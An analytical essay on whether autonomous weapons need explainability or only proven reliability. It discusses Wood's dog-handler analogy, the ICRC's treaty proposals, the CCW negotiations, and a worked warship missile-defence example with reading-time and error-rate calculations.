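Some philosophers argue that a military should focus on proving that a system works and not require that soldiers can explain it. Opponents, including the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reply that nobody can responsibly use a weapon whose behaviour they do not understand. The two sides agree more than they seem to, because "transparency" can mean being able to predict a weapon's behaviour before use, see its status during use or have a record afterwards.

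### The case that a good record is enough

Soldiers often use equipment they can't explain. Few radio operators know how their sets encrypt speech, and it rarely matters. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, points out that many autonomous weapons contain no AI at all. A ship's close-in gun, for instance, identifies threats mainly by speed and heading. Wood argues that users of such a weapon need to be able to predict when it will and won't work, but don't need to know why.

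Wood extends this argument to opaque AI, whose inner workings people cannot follow, by comparing it to a combat assault dog. Nobody can read a dog's mind, but a handler who has trained with the dog for months can usually tell what it is about to do. An animal psychologist might explain the dog's drives better than the handler and still predict its actions less well. Wood says he can recognise at least six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy. A written list would not help a stranger much, because "faster and more frantic" means little to someone who has never seen Buddy sniff normally.

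Medical ethicists similarly argue that where people understand causes poorly, careful testing is a better basis for trusting diagnostic software than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the plausible theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. The ethicists warn that choosing a less accurate diagnostic system because it is easier to explain can lead to deaths. On their view, hospitals should still use each system only for tasks on which someone has tested it.

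Explanations of AI can also mislead. Wood describes two nearly identical heat maps of the same photograph of a dog. One showed the evidence that it was a Siberian husky, and the other showed the evidence that it was a transverse flute. He also worries that commanders will treat explainability as a formality and give the system to people who barely know it. He thinks explanations mostly help the engineers who design and repair a system. A report by the Swedish defence research agency FOI, listed by We Count, reached a similar conclusion about the techniques available at the time.

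The comparison with dogs is limited because a handler works with one dog for years, while a unit may receive a new crate of attack drones every week and fly each drone once. Soldiers can apply what they learn from one drone to other identical ones, but a software update can change all of them overnight. Wood also assumes that developers act in good faith, that the weapon does not learn during its mission, and that developers set weapons to miss a target rather than risk hitting the wrong one. This last assumption did not hold for the Patriot software that misidentified the Tornado in 2003, which used very broad criteria.

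### The case for knowing more

A good record is evidence of a system's reliability only in the conditions in which it was used. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues discussed a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. It did so because hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who could go home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

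An accurate prediction can still mislead a military planner who does not know what it depends on. Suppose software ranks supply roads by the risk of ambush and rates one road as very safe because nearly every convoy on it has got through. Those convoys had armoured escorts, which the software does not take into account. The rating is accurate until a planner relies on it and moves the escorts elsewhere. People who consider proven reliability sufficient can fairly answer that nobody had tested the software for assigning escorts. But the planner can respect that limit only if someone has explained what the tests covered, and that explanation is a form of transparency.

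*Trust but Verify* (Roff and Danks, 2018) distinguishes the trust people place in a predictable or reliable tool from the deeper trust soldiers have in one another, which rests on understanding another's values, beliefs and dispositions. Roff and Danks argue that soldiers need the deeper kind with a truly autonomous weapon, because it won't be predictable enough in a changing battle for the first kind. A sergeant can often guess what a corporal will do in an unfamiliar village from knowing what the corporal wants to achieve and would refuse to do. For a weapon, the nearest equivalent is knowing its goals, which goal takes priority when they conflict, and which limits it always keeps. This argument is more persuasive for a drone that plans its own mission than for a gun that only shoots down missiles.

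The law of war provides a different reason for transparency. Its rules on distinguishing military targets from civilians (distinction) and avoiding excessive civilian harm (proportionality) call for human judgement, but an autonomous weapon selects its target after a person has activated it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) therefore argues that commanders must judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, for the whole area and period in which the weapon is active.

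To judge whether a weapon is acceptable to use in a given place, commanders need to know what kinds of mistake it makes, as well as how often. Suppose two weapons each hit the wrong object once in 1,000 engagements, but one mistakenly hits abandoned trucks and the other hits buses full of passengers. They are equally reliable, but a commander could lawfully use the first in places where the second would be unacceptable. Tests can reveal much about the kinds of mistake a weapon makes, even if nobody can explain its neural network.

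Finally, people have to answer for what a weapon does, including when a reliable weapon fails. The Forge, an Australian defence website, reasonably warns that commanders who cannot account for an AI's conclusion may be unable to meet the standards of justification that their doctrine demands. But if someone has kept a record, a commander can give a good account of a decision without explaining the network, by describing what the tests had shown, why the commander thought the conditions matched them, and what the display showed at the time.

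### The Red Cross and unpredictable weapons

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes unpredictable weapons as those whose operator cannot predict the outcome of using force. An ICRC expert quoted by Al-Monitor (2026) stressed that the organisation is not asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons.

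According to the ICRC, using a weapon whose output a person cannot understand, predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing". If the user cannot direct it at a specific military target or limit its effects, existing law prohibits it as indiscriminate. The ICRC is especially concerned about weapons that keep learning after activation and about complex swarms, whose combined behaviour may be hard to foresee. Wood's argument excludes weapons that learn during a mission, which he accepts can be much less predictable. Their disagreement is therefore about opaque models that stay fixed during use.

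The ICRC's paper is ambiguous about those models. Its summary calls for a ban on weapons whose "functioning and effects" people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, while its detailed recommendation refers only to effects. The difference matters for a well-tested neural network that defends a ship far from land, because its developers may be able to predict its effects quite well but unable to explain how it functions. The narrower wording seems better, since it is a weapon's effects that harm civilians, and a ban based on functioning could rule out a predictable weapon in favour of a less accurate one. The paper does not cover decision-support systems.

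Governments have struggled over the same terms in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons. In January 2026, some participants complained that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was no longer in the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The language was back by the summer, and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised a draft paragraph that required all three, along with explainability.

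The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. In a United Nations transcript of preparations for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chairman describes a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. He does not mention explainability. Austria's delegate complains that a few delegations forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the full conference in November did not adopt a mandate to negotiate a treaty because of American and Russian opposition.

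Even an agreed duty to "understand" a weapon would not settle how much understanding is enough. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, notes that commanders lack clear guidelines on this.

### Applying the arguments to one ship

A hypothetical warship has a missile-defence system with an automatic mode. In 3,000 test encounters with friendly aircraft, the system never classified one as a missile. It relies on a neural network that nobody can fully explain. The table shows which kinds of transparency each argument supports for this system.

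| Argument | Prediction before use | Status during use | Record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven reliability is enough | Yes, because the crew must know where the test results apply | Yes, to show whether those conditions still hold | Mainly for engineers |
| Reliability is known only for tested conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes, to learn about new conditions |
| Trust needs grounds for prediction | Yes, built up in training | Partly, to confirm that the system is behaving as expected | Partly, as material for training |
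| Commanders must judge distinction and proportionality | Yes, before activation | Yes, if there is still time to stop | No, it comes too late for the judgement |
| Responsibility needs a record | No | No | Yes |

None of these arguments requires the system to display its reasons for classifying a particular track while the crew is deciding whether to stop it. Wood's case against relying on explanations is convincing for that moment, but it does not justify hiding the system's status. He argues that explainable AI would not have prevented the USS Vincennes disaster, because the crew and the machine worked together badly, but a clearer display of altitude might have helped that crew. The crew of USS Gettysburg could not have learned from a perfect test record that their identification equipment had become faulty since the tests.

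The balance is different for an analyst who has an hour to compare the reasons for a proposed target with other evidence. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against all opaque medical AI. This is compatible with Wood's point that explanations are useless during a mission if nobody is there to read them. When nobody can check a system's answers during use, people need stronger grounds for relying on it beforehand.

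### What a crew can read in 12 seconds

A missile flying just above the waves stays hidden from a ship's radar until it comes over the horizon. Engineers estimate the distance in kilometres as

d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂),

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. For a radar at 16 metres and a missile at 4 metres, d is about 25 km. A missile at 300 metres per second covers that distance in about 83 seconds, and one at 900 metres per second takes about 28.

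The crew gets only part of that time. Suppose the system needs 5 seconds to confirm the track, and its interceptor must hit the missile at least 5 km from the ship after a 5-second flight.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From detection to impact | 83 seconds | 28 seconds |
| From detection until the missile is 5 km away | 67 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Left after the interceptor's flight | 62 seconds | 17 seconds |
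| Left after the system confirms the track | 57 seconds | 12 seconds |

A person who reads four words a second could read 48 words in 12 seconds, with no time left to think about them. If four of the faster missiles arrive together, the crew has 3 seconds for each. In that time they could read a short warning such as "identification equipment faulty", but not a list of reasons. With 57 seconds, the crew could also make an independent check, such as calling the aircraft on another radio channel.

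Some deadlines are set by procedure rather than by physical limits. The Cove describes a commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that a partner country's model has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. The legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander has never met the people who built the intelligence picture over 16 hours, and has to ask by radio whose standard applies. Staff could have settled that question before the shift began, and doing such work early is often the easiest way to give people more time.

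### Secrecy, radio silence and crowded screens

An operator may lack the security clearance to read an accurate explanation. Suppose a system classifies a radar signal as hostile because it matches a secret recording of an enemy transmitter. Displaying that reason would reveal to every gunner what the intelligence services had recorded. Coalitions face the same difficulty, since a country may share a model's recommendations with its allies but not the data used to train it.

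Commanders can give crews a rule, such as "do not use automatic mode within 10 km of land", without revealing the secret reason for it. The rule is easy to follow but can fail in unfamiliar places. If its purpose is to avoid misleading radar reflections from the shore, the crew should also be careful near a large offshore oil platform, but a crew that knows only the rule has no reason to be. Knowing the reason for a limit can therefore help people apply it in untested conditions. People who argue that proven reliability is enough tend to understate this benefit, though Wood himself accepts that knowing why a system behaves as it does might help soldiers learn its limits faster.

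An enemy can also learn from explanations. If a captured drone contains a file stating that it looks for a gun barrel and a warm engine, the enemy knows what to cover. Leaving out the file gives only limited protection, because the enemy can still study the captured recognition model. Logs are easier to protect because the drone can encrypt each entry with a key that cannot decrypt it, while the decryption key stays at base. An enemy who captures the drone then cannot read the log, but the owner can if the drone comes back.

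Any transmission can reveal the position of a drone or ship, so commanders sometimes forbid transmitting altogether. When short messages are acceptable, a machine can send its status much faster than evidence such as a picture. On a link that carries 10,000 bits a second, a 100-byte status message takes 0.08 seconds, while a one-megabyte picture takes about 13 minutes. Even the short message may be enough for an enemy to locate the machine. If the machine sends nothing, the commander has only what people learned before launch.

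One person supervising many machines can receive too much information. If 20 drones each send one notice every two minutes, the supervisor receives one every six seconds on average. A designer can reduce this by showing only changes that require a decision, but then the software chooses what the supervisor sees. Testers need to check that filter as carefully as they check the drones, because the supervisor won't see a warning that it wrongly suppresses.

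### Proposed answers and their weak points

Crews can learn in training where a system fails and why, while they have time to ask questions. Wood, Roff and Danks would all support long practice with the system. RUSI's *Trust in AI* adds that good performance alone cannot produce appropriate trust, which also depends on training, leadership and how a command is organised. But training describes the system as it was, and an update or a faulty sensor can change its limits the next day, so training has to be combined with a live status display. Months of practice are also hard to justify for a cheap drone that the manufacturer changes every few weeks.

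Engineers can sometimes use a short list of rules instead of a neural network, so that people can follow every step. This makes some errors easier to find, but the rules can still be wrong. The Patriot system misclassified a landing Tornado jet as a missile using criteria that were simple enough to write down. Simple rules may also be easier for an enemy to work out, and they work poorly for tasks such as recognising a camouflaged vehicle in a photograph.

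The choice between an opaque model and a simple but less accurate one depends partly on how much time people have to check each case. Suppose the opaque model makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases and the simple one makes 40. If users cannot catch any of the opaque model's errors, the simple model is better only when they can catch more than half of its errors. An analyst with an hour for each case might do that, but a crew with 12 seconds almost certainly would not, and would be safer with the opaque model if the tests were sound.

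Logs kept for later review take none of the operator's time and can stay secret. The Cove proposes that units keep a record for each AI-derived strike that lists the model, its stated confidence, the checks people made and any doubts about the training data. Such records would help investigators assign responsibility and help engineers see what to fix. They can't protect the people in the first accident, and a log stored on a weapon is lost when the weapon explodes unless the weapon has already transmitted it. If the log leaves out what the operator's screen showed, investigators may blame the operator for overlooking information that never appeared.

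The ICRC recommends limits on targets, area, duration and scale, and would allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present. It notes that most such weapons already operate away from civilians and that a person supervises nearly all of them. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that unreliability should restrict how, when and where a weapon operates, but does not justify a blanket conclusion about all autonomous weapons.

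These limits reduce danger even when nobody knows why a weapon makes mistakes. Suppose that one civilian boat enters each 100 square kilometres of sea every hour, and that a weapon wrongly attacks one boat in 200. If it patrols 400 square kilometres for six hours, it meets about 24 boats and makes one wrongful attack in roughly eight missions. If it covers 25 square kilometres for half an hour, it meets an average of 0.125 boats and makes one wrongful attack in about 1,600 missions.

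The ICRC would also restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries troops temporarily and may return to civilian use before the weapon strikes. An enemy could exploit this limit by moving soldiers in buses, just as it could move a target outside the permitted area. Commanders who lose targets this way will be under pressure to widen the limits, and each time they do, the weapon may operate in conditions that its tests did not cover.
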